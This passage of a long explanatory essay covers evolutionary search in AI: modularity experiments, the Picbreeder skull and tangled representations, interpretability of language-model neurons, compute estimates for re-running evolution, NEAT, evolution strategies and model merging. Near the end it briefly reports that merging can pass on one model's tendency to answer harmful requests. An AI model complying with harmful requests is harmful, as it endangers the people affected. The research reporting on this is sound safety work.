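Simon illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Telephone calls keep interrupting them, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when they put it down. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but he loses only the one he is working on when the phone rings.

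Suppose that a call comes 1% of the time while a watchmaker is adding a part. Tempus then gets through all 1,000 parts without a call about once in 23,000 attempts, since 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004. Hora completes a unit of ten in nine attempts out of ten. The average number of parts a watchmaker has to handle to finish an assembly of n parts is

(1/0.99^n − 1) / 0.01

For n = 10 this gives 10.6, so Hora handles about 1,170 parts per watch. For n = 1,000 it gives 2.3 million, so Hora is about 2,000 times as productive. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000.

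Simon called systems like Hora's watches nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. Over short periods each part behaves almost independently, and over long periods it responds only to the overall state of the others. Simon's example was a well-insulated building whose rooms contain thinly partitioned cubicles. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take far longer to even out. Someone studying the whole building therefore needs only one temperature per room.

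The parable explains why evolution needs stable intermediate stages, but a genetic algorithm that copies its best string unchanged already has such stages. Selection by score alone does not favour designs with separable parts, so something else has to favour them.

### Goals that change but share parts

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, found that a changing goal can do this. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and used two goals:

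- (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)
- (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

Both goals require the circuit to compute whether X differs from Y and whether Z differs from W. The goals differ only in how the circuit combines the two results.

When the goal stayed the same, the circuits that evolved worked but had no separable parts. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the goals every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a block for each XOR and a third block that combined the results. After each switch, the population needed only a few generations to adapt. They got a similar result with small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right of a grid of pixels.

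Switching goals favours modules because they make it easier to adapt after each switch. In a circuit with a separate block for combining answers, one or two mutations in that block can turn AND into OR. In a tangled circuit, the same change may require many mutations at once, because the gates that combine the answers also help to calculate them. Kashtan and Alon write that changing goals seem to guide the population to a region where good solutions for each goal lie close together.

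To measure this, they used a score that compares the connections inside groups of nodes with the number that chance would put there:

Q = sum over all groups of [ l / L − (d / 2L)² ]

Here L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside a group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the group's nodes. A computer tries many ways of dividing the network into groups and keeps the one with the highest Q.

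Suppose a network has eight nodes in two groups of four, with every pair inside a group connected and one connection between the groups. L is 13, each group has l = 6 and d = 13, and Q is 2 × (6/13 − 1/4) = 0.42. If four of the 13 connections lay inside each group and five ran between the groups, Q for the same division would be only 0.12.

Small networks can get a fairly high Q by luck, so Kashtan and Alon rescaled it:

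Q_m = (Q − Q_random) / (Q_max − Q_random)

Q_random is the average value for shuffled networks in which each node keeps its number of connections, and Q_max is the highest value such a network could reach. A score of 0 means a network is no more modular than the average shuffled network, and 1 means it is as modular as possible.

The score measures wiring only, so it would miss stray interactions like those in Thompson's tone detector.

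The method also depends on choosing related goals, because selection would not preserve the XOR blocks if the tasks were unrelated. Even with suitable goals, the modules tended to disappear once the goal stopped changing, because a circuit without modules can often meet any single goal at least as well with fewer parts. An engineer would need to stop the search while the goals were still changing, then choose a circuit that met the current goal.

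### A cost for connections

Biologists do not know how often natural environments change in this way. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, proposed a cause of modularity that is always present. Connections in a living network take up space, material and energy, so selection should favour fewer and shorter ones.

They tested this on a neural network with eight inputs, four for the pixels on the left of a simple artificial retina and four for those on the right. The network had to detect whether both sides showed one of a set of patterns, and this goal never changed. In half of the experiment, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other half it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, but the algorithm applied this criterion in only a quarter of its comparisons, because a network with no connections would have the lowest connection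 cost.

| After 25,000 generations | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which left and right inputs belonged to different modules | None | 56% |

The penalty on connections did not make the networks worse at the task. A connection between the left and right halves is useful only near the end, where the network combines its two answers. Deleting one anywhere else reduces the penalty and does little harm to performance. Clune and colleagues then changed the task from detecting patterns on both sides to detecting one on either side. The networks that had evolved with the penalty adapted in fewer generations, even though nobody had selected them for that ability.

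Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, applied the same connection cost to tasks made up of problems within problems. Networks with the cost became modular and hierarchical, performed better, and adapted faster than networks without it, which did not develop a matching hierarchy. Hierarchy improved adaptation even among equally modular networks. This comes closer to Simon's parts within parts than the earlier experiments did.

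Other researchers have found causes of modularity that involve neither a connection cost nor changing goals. In many simulations, a mutation adds a random amount to the strength of a connection. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues from Alon's group instead multiplied the strength by a random factor, which they considered closer to biology. A weak connection then stays weak, since even doubling a strength of 0.01 gives only 0.02. Unneeded connections therefore fade and seldom come back, and if the goal has separate parts, the remaining network is modular. Some theorists doubt that biological modules require any selection, because networks that grow by copying their own nodes can become modular as a side effect. These results make it harder to say which cause mattered most in nature, but they give engineers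 several ways to produce modularity.

A bigger limitation is that the retina task divides neatly into two halves. When the parts of a task have a lot of work in common, using fewer connections or gates can make those parts harder to separate. This may be why Miller's group found no reusable modules in its efficient multipliers, since neighbouring digits can share gates. A connection cost therefore helps to expose divisions that a task already has, but there is little reason to expect it to create them.

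### The Picbreeder skull

Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, provides the clearest comparison between an evolved network and one with the same behaviour but a different history. The site showed each visitor 15 images, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the neuroevolution method NEAT produced the next set from the networks that generated the chosen images. Visitors had no assigned target. Most random networks of this kind produce blobs, but people found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

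Each image comes from one small neural network. For each pixel, the network takes the horizontal and vertical position and the distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Researchers can also display any neuron's activity at every pixel as an image, so they can see everything the network computes.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the two pictures look identical.

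The neurons in the two networks produce very different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues to the end, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Its neurons produce only 24 distinct patterns. The trained copy's neurons produce many more, some with fine ripples that look nothing like a skull, and left-right symmetry doesn't appear until the output layer.

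Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing any weight only distorted the image. They chose which examples to print, but published the full set so that readers could check whether those were typical. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

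A single neuron near the input can account for the symmetry by computing a bell-shaped function of the horizontal position x, which has the same value at x and −x. If later neurons receive the horizontal position only through that neuron, everything they draw must be symmetrical, and a mutation that widens one eye also widens the other. A network that has learned the two sides separately needs matching changes in two places to widen both eyes.

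Kumar and colleagues call the structure of the copy a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several disconnected places. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that training towards a specific objective tends to produce such structures, and that the resulting networks are worse at generalising, creating new things and continuing to learn. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which handles each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the difference in causal terms by noting that two networks can match on every observation and still behave differently when someone intervenes in them, as an engineer does when changing one part of a design.

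The skull's structure seems to come from its evolutionary history. Its ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps of the lineage, and one of them looked like a face long before any looked like a skull. Each later image inherited these features. The copy trained by gradient descent went more or less directly to the finished picture, so symmetry was never the main thing it had learned.

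### What the skull can and cannot establish

Kumar and colleagues do not conclude from this comparison that evolution produces cleaner networks than gradient descent, and they cite an experiment that counts against that conclusion. In 2011 Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks toward some Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people guiding the selection. The evolved networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the lack of a fixed target mattered more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, although extra size is only indirect evidence of a tangled structure.

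People also contributed a lot to the original search. Unlike a fitness function that compares pixels, Picbreeder's visitors like symmetrical pictures and tend to keep those that look as if they could lead to something interesting. Picbreeder therefore shows what evolution can do when people select according to their taste, which is quite different from the blind search that Thompson and Layzell ran.

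The two networks also differed in how freely their parts could connect. NEAT starts with a small network and only occasionally adds a neuron or a connection, and the original skull network grew this way. Gradient descent could not reproduce the picture in that network's arrangement, so the researchers gave the copy full layers, which let it use every connection between neighbouring layers from the start without penalty. The experiments that penalised connections suggest that this difference alone would produce some of the tangle. A fairer test would train the copy with a penalty on its connections, and the researchers accept that carefully chosen penalties might help.

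Training a copy on a single picture also does little to favour learning symmetry as a rule, since memorising the two sides separately gets the same score. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it learns their common structure. They think it might do so, or might just accumulate more fragments.

The researchers deal more convincingly with the objection that the copy is as tidy as the original and people are just examining it the wrong way. A network can represent an idea with a combination of neurons instead of a single one, and images of individual neurons would then look disordered. The researchers therefore also examined combinations of neurons, and changed many weights at once in random directions. Only the original skull still varied in sensible ways.

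### From the skull to language models

Whether large models have the same problem is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues' evidence came from models that were already old or have since become so. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but when asked to add three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten each time instead of nine. An image generator from March 2025 could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board using many narrow rules, each applying to particular squares.

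GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training could have covered the gap without joining the fragments, just as the copied skull is perfect on the outside. This is possible, but then a model's successes hardly count against the hypothesis, even though its failures count as evidence for it. Researchers have to look inside the model to settle the question.

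For years, their findings seemed to support the pessimists. Many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues thought polysemanticity and superposition were probably both consequences of fractured, entangled wiring.

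In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of this evidence. The paper estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters.

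Goodfire's later paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this more directly. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model each time it ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's workings can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the artificial features researchers had been using instead.

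Research at Anthropic points to a similar conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to two inputs with little in common, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the name "John" for both.

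These figures depend on what counts as one job. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% in a 2023 study to 90% also compares different models and methods. When Cammarata re-examined the 2023 model, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a very large increase for the same network, and much of it must come from better tools. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models do compress concepts into overlapping combinations, but in the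 channel that carries information between layers.

Readable neurons would weaken the case that large models are badly entangled, but they would be weaker evidence about whether the models are fractured. A model could have one set of clear neurons for adding pencils and another for adding chickens, and checking neurons one at a time would not reveal the duplication. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. The neurons might be working together usefully or needlessly duplicating each other.

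A brain can have separable parts even when its individual neurons do not have single, clear roles. UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile* reports on recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex. Most cells responded to several kinds of information, but researchers could still tell from a cell's responses which functional module it belonged to. The cortex is divided at a larger scale than the single cell. Nanda similarly worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning in a language model could still contribute to something harmful in combination with others.

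### How much of the opacity comes from evolution

In simulated networks, evolution seems to cause little of the tangle. Using the same kind of algorithm, Kashtan and Alon got tangled circuits with a fixed goal and modular ones with changing goals. Clune and colleagues got modular networks by adding a penalty for connections. Gradient descent, with a fixed target and no such penalty, produced a tangled network for a skull image that another network had represented tidily. A fixed goal and unpenalized connections are therefore more likely causes, and most of the searches in earlier sections had both. Language models may have avoided the worst of the tangle because predicting many kinds of text is a huge collection of tasks with shared parts, much like Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. Nobody has yet tested that explanation on a large model.

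Evolved hardware poses an additional problem because a search can penalize only connections that it can count, which excludes the stray effects in Thompson's chip and Layzell's motherboard. Varying the goal would not have removed these effects either, but varying the hardware might, as Thompson proposed.

A part can also be separable without being reusable. An evolved XOR block with two inputs and one output is easy to reuse because four tests cover everything it can do. The weight that opens the skull's mouth is easy to explain, but it has no interface through which another network could use it. To produce parts that fit into other systems, a search would probably have to test them in several systems as they evolve.

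## Evolving neural networks and learning algorithms from scratch

One argument holds that evolutionary search could produce minds because natural evolution did. This argument depends on having enough computation. Researchers have since estimated how much computation natural evolution used, and have tried to design searches that need far less.

### The computation in natural evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the cost of simulating all the nervous systems of the past billion years. They ignored the earlier history of life, because engineers can plug in a computer and don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly makes 10^24. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25. To get through a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run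 a billion times faster than life did:

operations per second = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per second for one neuron

The most detailed neuron models need up to about 10^10 operations per second, which gives a total of 10^44. Shulman and Bostrom put the low end at 10^31. That seems to be about a thousand times too low, because the least demanding models they mention need 1 to 10 operations per second for each neuron, which gives at least 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and they calculated that another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

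Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a simpler estimate, the "evolution anchor". It was one of six ways of forecasting a model whose effects would match those of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, which performs perhaps 10^4 operations per second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, so the total is

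10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

A machine that performed 10^21 operations a second, roughly what a million fast AI chips can do, would need about three trillion years to perform 10^41 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's range works out at 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations, so the two estimates are compatible. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt derived upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 from the energy that animals consume. For comparison, Epoch AI noted in 2022 that training Google's PaLM language model had taken about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

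An engineer could probably evolve intelligence with less computation than nature used. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immunity to parasites, and the fitness signal was noisy, since clever animals often died by accident. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could find no basis for choosing between those figures. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations to train. On the evolution anchor's figures, prehistoric animals performed more operations than that in one second.

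The estimates could also be too low, because they leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Natural evolution needed no simulated physics, and neither did Thompson when he tested circuits on a real chip. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that evolving intelligence requires a realistic world, and thought that simple artificial environments designed to reward reasoning might work better.

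Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% but found it useful as a rough upper limit on the computation needed. She estimated about a 10% chance that 2020 methods would need even more.

### Are minds easy to evolve?

All these figures assume that a single run of evolution is enough. Shulman and Bostrom contrasted two possibilities. A smooth path may lead from simple nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. Or intelligence may take so much luck that only one planet in 10^1000 produces it. Either way, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where minds evolved, so human existence alone cannot settle it. If the rate were one planet in a million, an engineer would need about a million runs on average, and Cotra's 10^41 operations would become 10^47.

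The strength of this objection depends on an unsolved problem about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose ten people will exist if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in one of those ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for the outcome with more people. This favours tails by a factor of 100, which cancels the first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely.

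The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because observers like us would then be far more common. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that many people will distrust an argument that reaches such a strong conclusion almost whatever the evidence is. If the Self-Sampling Assumption is used alone, the details of Earth's history matter more.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants evolved their intelligence separately too. Human observers could have existed without any of these animals, so the selection effect doesn't guarantee their intelligence. This suggests that the path from a primitive nervous system to a crow's brain is not extremely hard for evolution to find. It is weaker evidence about how nervous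 systems first arose, or about the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence, both of which may have needed luck.

The timing of human evolution gives another clue. Suppose that evolution had to get through n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that complete them all in time, the share that finish within the first t years is proportional to t^n. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion of the Earth's roughly 5.6 billion habitable years, so the share of successful planets that finish this early is

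(4.5 / 5.6)^n

This is about 22% for seven hard steps and about 1% for 20. A long series of hard steps is therefore unlikely, but the calculation can't rule out one or two extremely difficult steps.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but do not refute it. They also distinguished the claim that engineers can re-run evolution from the claim that intelligence is not extremely hard to build. The second claim could be true even if no computer ever matches evolution's 10^41 operations, since engineers may find another method.

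### NEAT's growing networks

One way to save computation is to search small networks before large ones. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, a method that does this and was later used for Picbreeder.

They also wanted to fix a problem with crossover. A network with hidden neurons A, B and C works just as well if its genotype lists them as C, B, A. But cutting those two genotypes after the first neuron and swapping the ends produces A, B, A and C, B, C, and each offspring lacks one of the three neurons. Ten hidden neurons can appear in 3.6 million orders, so two good parents will seldom list them in the same order.

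NEAT avoids this by keeping a record of where each connection came from:

1. The search starts with networks that have no hidden neurons.
2. Mutations change weights, add connections, or split a connection by putting a neuron in the middle of it. Every new connection gets the next number in a running count, and its descendants keep that number.
3. Crossover lines up the parents' connections by number. The offspring takes matching connections from either parent at random and the rest from the fitter parent.
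4. Similar networks form a species and share their scores, which gives new structures the protection that SPECS later borrowed for circuits.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart that had to balance two poles. It needed about 3,600 trials on average. When they prevented the networks from growing, it needed about 30,000 trials and failed in 80% of runs. Without species, it needed about 25,600 trials and failed in a quarter of runs. Without crossover, it needed about 5,600 trials and never failed, so crossover helped, but much less than growth or species did.

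In a harder version, the network received the positions of the cart and poles but not their speeds. One of the solutions had a single hidden neuron connected to itself. Stanley and Miikkulainen could explain that this neuron tracked how the difference between the two angles was changing, which was enough to control the cart without working out each pole's speed. Small networks like this are easier to explain than those from a search that starts with a hundred cells. But NEAT needs a separate gene for every connection, which becomes impractical for networks with billions of connections.

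### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies scale much better. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the family of methods in Germany, beginning in the 1960s. The version that researchers now use on large neural networks keeps one set of weights, tests many slightly altered copies, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored best. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the formula behind it:

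gradient of the average score = (1/σ) × average of [ v × f(μ + σv) ]

Here μ is the current set of weights, v is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, σ sets the size of the alterations, and f is the fitness function. The formula gives the direction in which the average score of the altered copies rises fastest. Like other evolutionary searches, this method needs only the copies' scores.

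Suppose a model has two weights, now 1 and 2, and its score is −(first − 3)² − (second − 1)². The best weights are therefore 3 and 1, but the algorithm doesn't know that. With σ = 0.1 and four hand-picked alterations instead of random ones, the scores are:

| v | Altered weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1, 2.1 | −4.82 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.9, 1.9 | −5.22 |
| (1, −1) | 1.1, 1.9 | −4.42 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.9, 2.1 | −5.62 |

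Multiplying each v by its score, averaging, and dividing by 0.1 gives (4, −2), which is exactly the gradient at that point. Adding one-tenth of the gradient to the weights moves them to 1.4 and 1.8 and raises the score from −5 to −3.2.

With random alterations, the estimate is right only on average, and in large models it is extremely noisy. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error for a table of d weights and N random directions, assuming that the score changes linearly over such small distances:

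average squared error = (d + 1)/N × squared length of the true gradient

A single table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 17 million entries. With 30 directions, the typical error is about 750 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take 17 million directions. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, gives the exact gradient with about as much computation as running the network three times.

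This version of evolution is also much closer to gradient training than to Thompson's or Koza's searches. Every candidate has the same wiring, so the search cannot produce a new structure. Its successes are therefore only weak evidence that open-ended variation and selection can build a mind.

The method is nevertheless easy to divide among many computers. Each computer can recreate the others' random numbers from a short seed, so the machines need to exchange only scores. Salimans, Ho and colleagues took ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk, using 1,440 processor cores, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

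### AutoML-Zero and evolved learning rules

A more ambitious search evolves the learning method itself. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) started from empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from the right answer. The search could fill these parts with any of 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector.

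The search had to find something like this simple learning rule. Suppose the weights are 0 and 0, the input is (1, 2) and the right answer is 3. The program multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds the results to predict 0. It subtracts the prediction from the right answer to get an error of 3, scales the error down to 0.3, multiplies that by the inputs, and adds the results to the weights. The weights become 0.3 and 0.6, and the prediction for the same input rises to 1.5. Without the scaling step, the weights would become 3 and 6 and the prediction would be 15, farther from the right answer than before. Most of these instructions are useful only when the others are present, much as in Friedberg's programs of the 1950s.

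Real and colleagues reported that an acceptable program could be as rare as one in 10^12. They made the tasks very small so that a processor core could test up to about 10,000 programs a second. At each step, the search removed the oldest program and added a mutated copy of the best program in a small random sample.

The search rediscovered linear models and gradient descent. It also rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation when it was limited to a restricted set of operations. It then evolved programs for a simplified image task, telling apart two kinds of object in small pictures. The best program was right 84.1% of the time, against 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model. It also beat both on three other sets of images. These baselines were modest, since specialised image networks of the time got about 99% on the harder task of choosing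 among all ten kinds of object.

Real and colleagues simplified the winning program by hand and recognised most of its parts, including noise added to the inputs and an average over past weights. But they wrote that they did not know why most of the programs evolved on a ten-class task set their learning rate from the average of their own weights.

A later search started from a standard training rule instead of from nothing, and produced something more useful. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved variations on the standard rule, then removed redundant code to get a short rule called Lion. Lion combines a running average of past gradients with the newest gradient, and moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that combination. It needs less memory than the usual rule because it stores one running average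 instead of two.

Google has used Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Engineers can substitute Lion for another training rule because it takes in gradients and outputs weight changes. The rule is only a few lines long and easy to read, but that doesn't make the networks it trains any easier to understand.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune proposed combining such searches in *AI-GAs* (2019). He described a "manual path" to AI, in which researchers identify the building blocks of intelligence and then work out how to fit them together. He expected this to be extremely difficult because there might be hundreds of blocks, each of which could interfere with others. Machine learning had repeatedly replaced hand-designed parts with learned ones, so he suggested that an algorithm could learn everything by searching for network architectures, learning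 algorithms, and the environments in which agents learn.

The search for environments is the least familiar part. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it with *POET*, in which obstacle courses and simulated two-legged walkers changed together. The system kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tried walkers from one course on another. Some walkers mastered courses that evolution strategies could not solve by training on them from the start. Hillis's evolving test cases had helped his sorting networks in a similar way, but his goal stayed the same throughout.

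In Clune's proposal, an AI-generating algorithm could use gradient training inside the evolutionary search, just as animals evolved brains that learn during their lives. This could avoid much of the computation needed to simulate natural evolution, although nobody knows how much.

The strongest AI models of 2026 come from gradient training rather than evolutionary search. Their developers chose the general architecture, and training set the weights, mostly using text and other data that people produced. Each word of text gives the model a separate prediction to correct, whereas an evolutionary search may get a single score for an entire lifetime of behaviour. The data also contain knowledge that people had already worked out, so training can start from the products of evolved intelligence and skip most of the process that created it. The success of gradient training fits Shulman and Bostrom's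 weaker claim that intelligence is not extremely hard to build, but it does not test the stronger claim about re-running evolution.

### Fine-tuning language models

Researchers have since returned to evolution strategies to improve models already trained with gradients. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies at a time. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must reach a target by combining given numbers. For instance, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

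Evolution strategies outperformed GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on all seven models tested, often by a wide margin. GRPO has a model write several answers to each question, then uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 31% to 67%, while GRPO reached 54%.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on two small models and got much better results from GRPO.

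| Accuracy on Countdown | Evolution, 2025 | GRPO, 2025 | Evolution, 2026 | GRPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Llama's evolutionary results were almost the same in both experiments, while its GRPO results more than doubled. Much of evolution's original advantage therefore seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline. Across four tasks, GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues describe the gaps as 3 to 4 percentage points, which is true of most of them, but Llama's gap on Countdown was 22 points.

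Surprisingly, 30 noisy samples are enough to adjust billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions matter for any one task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites related evidence that the score curves in only a few dimensions during fine-tuning. If so, random changes in the other directions do little harm to the score.

Evolution strategies may harm abilities that the training score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. With evolution strategies, its HellaSwag accuracy eventually fell by about 10%, mostly after progress on Countdown had stopped. With GRPO, it stayed steady. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies changed most of them and made an overall change about a thousand times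 as large as GRPO's.

The evidence is mixed. When Qiu and colleagues trained a larger model to give shorter answers, evolution changed its general behaviour less than GRPO did. The forgetting result comes from one small model and one test of earlier abilities, so it may not apply to large models.

Sarkar and colleagues made the method faster by building each random change to a table of weights from two short lists of numbers. A 4,096-by-4,096 table then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 17 million. Their system, EGGROLL, trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as the ordinary method when the population was large. Kaya and Hashemi show that this shortcut adds less than 0.1% to the noise for a 4,096-by-4,096 table. They also construct a case in which the average update pushes the weights away from the best solution, so the shortcut does not always estimate the gradient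 faithfully.

Kaya and Hashemi then halved the number of tests per random direction by comparing each candidate with the average of the others instead of with its own mirror image. On models of up to 14 billion parameters, their method beat EGGROLL significantly in 11 of 14 comparisons with equal running time. At the largest size, accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems was 8 percentage points higher. These gains are relative to EGGROLL, so they don't show that evolution has overtaken gradient methods.

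Evolution strategies may be most useful where gradients are hard to use. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to improve how well a model judges what it knows. The score depends on how the model's answer compares with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer, and this comparison is difficult to express as an ordinary training target.

Sarkar and colleagues also evolved a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit whole numbers, which ordinary gradient training handles poorly. With a population of more than a million, the model needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by a basic gradient method. Random guessing needs 8 bits, but good models have needed only about 1 on standard English tests since 2019. The experiment shows that evolution can train a language model, but the result is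 far from useful.

### Merging finished models

Evolution can also combine existing models. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes*, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They had one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at mathematics in English. A simplified version of their merging formula is:

new weight = original + a × (Japanese model − original) + b × (mathematics model − original)

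Suppose an original weight of 0.50 became 0.56 in the Japanese model and 0.42 in the mathematics model. Multiplying these changes by the mixing factors a = 0.7 and b = 0.5 and adding them to the original weight gives 0.502. The two changes nearly cancel, which may lose something useful. An evolutionary algorithm therefore chose different mixing factors for different layers and tested each set of factors on about 1,000 problems. On 250 other problems, the three source models scored 10%, 18% and 30%, and the merged model scored 52%. Allowing the search to also route signals through layers of different models raised the score to 55%.

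This works partly because all three models descend from Mistral 7B, so a given weight plays roughly the same role in each, as connections with the same innovation number do in NEAT. Averaging two networks whose neurons were in different orders would probably destroy what both had learned.

Merging combines models' abilities with little computation, but it doesn't keep the models as separate modules. Every weight can affect every ability, so engineers have to test the whole merged model again. A search that scores merged models only on mathematics doesn't select for preserving anything else. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that common merging methods could also pass on one model's tendency to answer harmful requests. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the data that guided the merge reduced the problem.

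### Could anyone trust an evolved mind?

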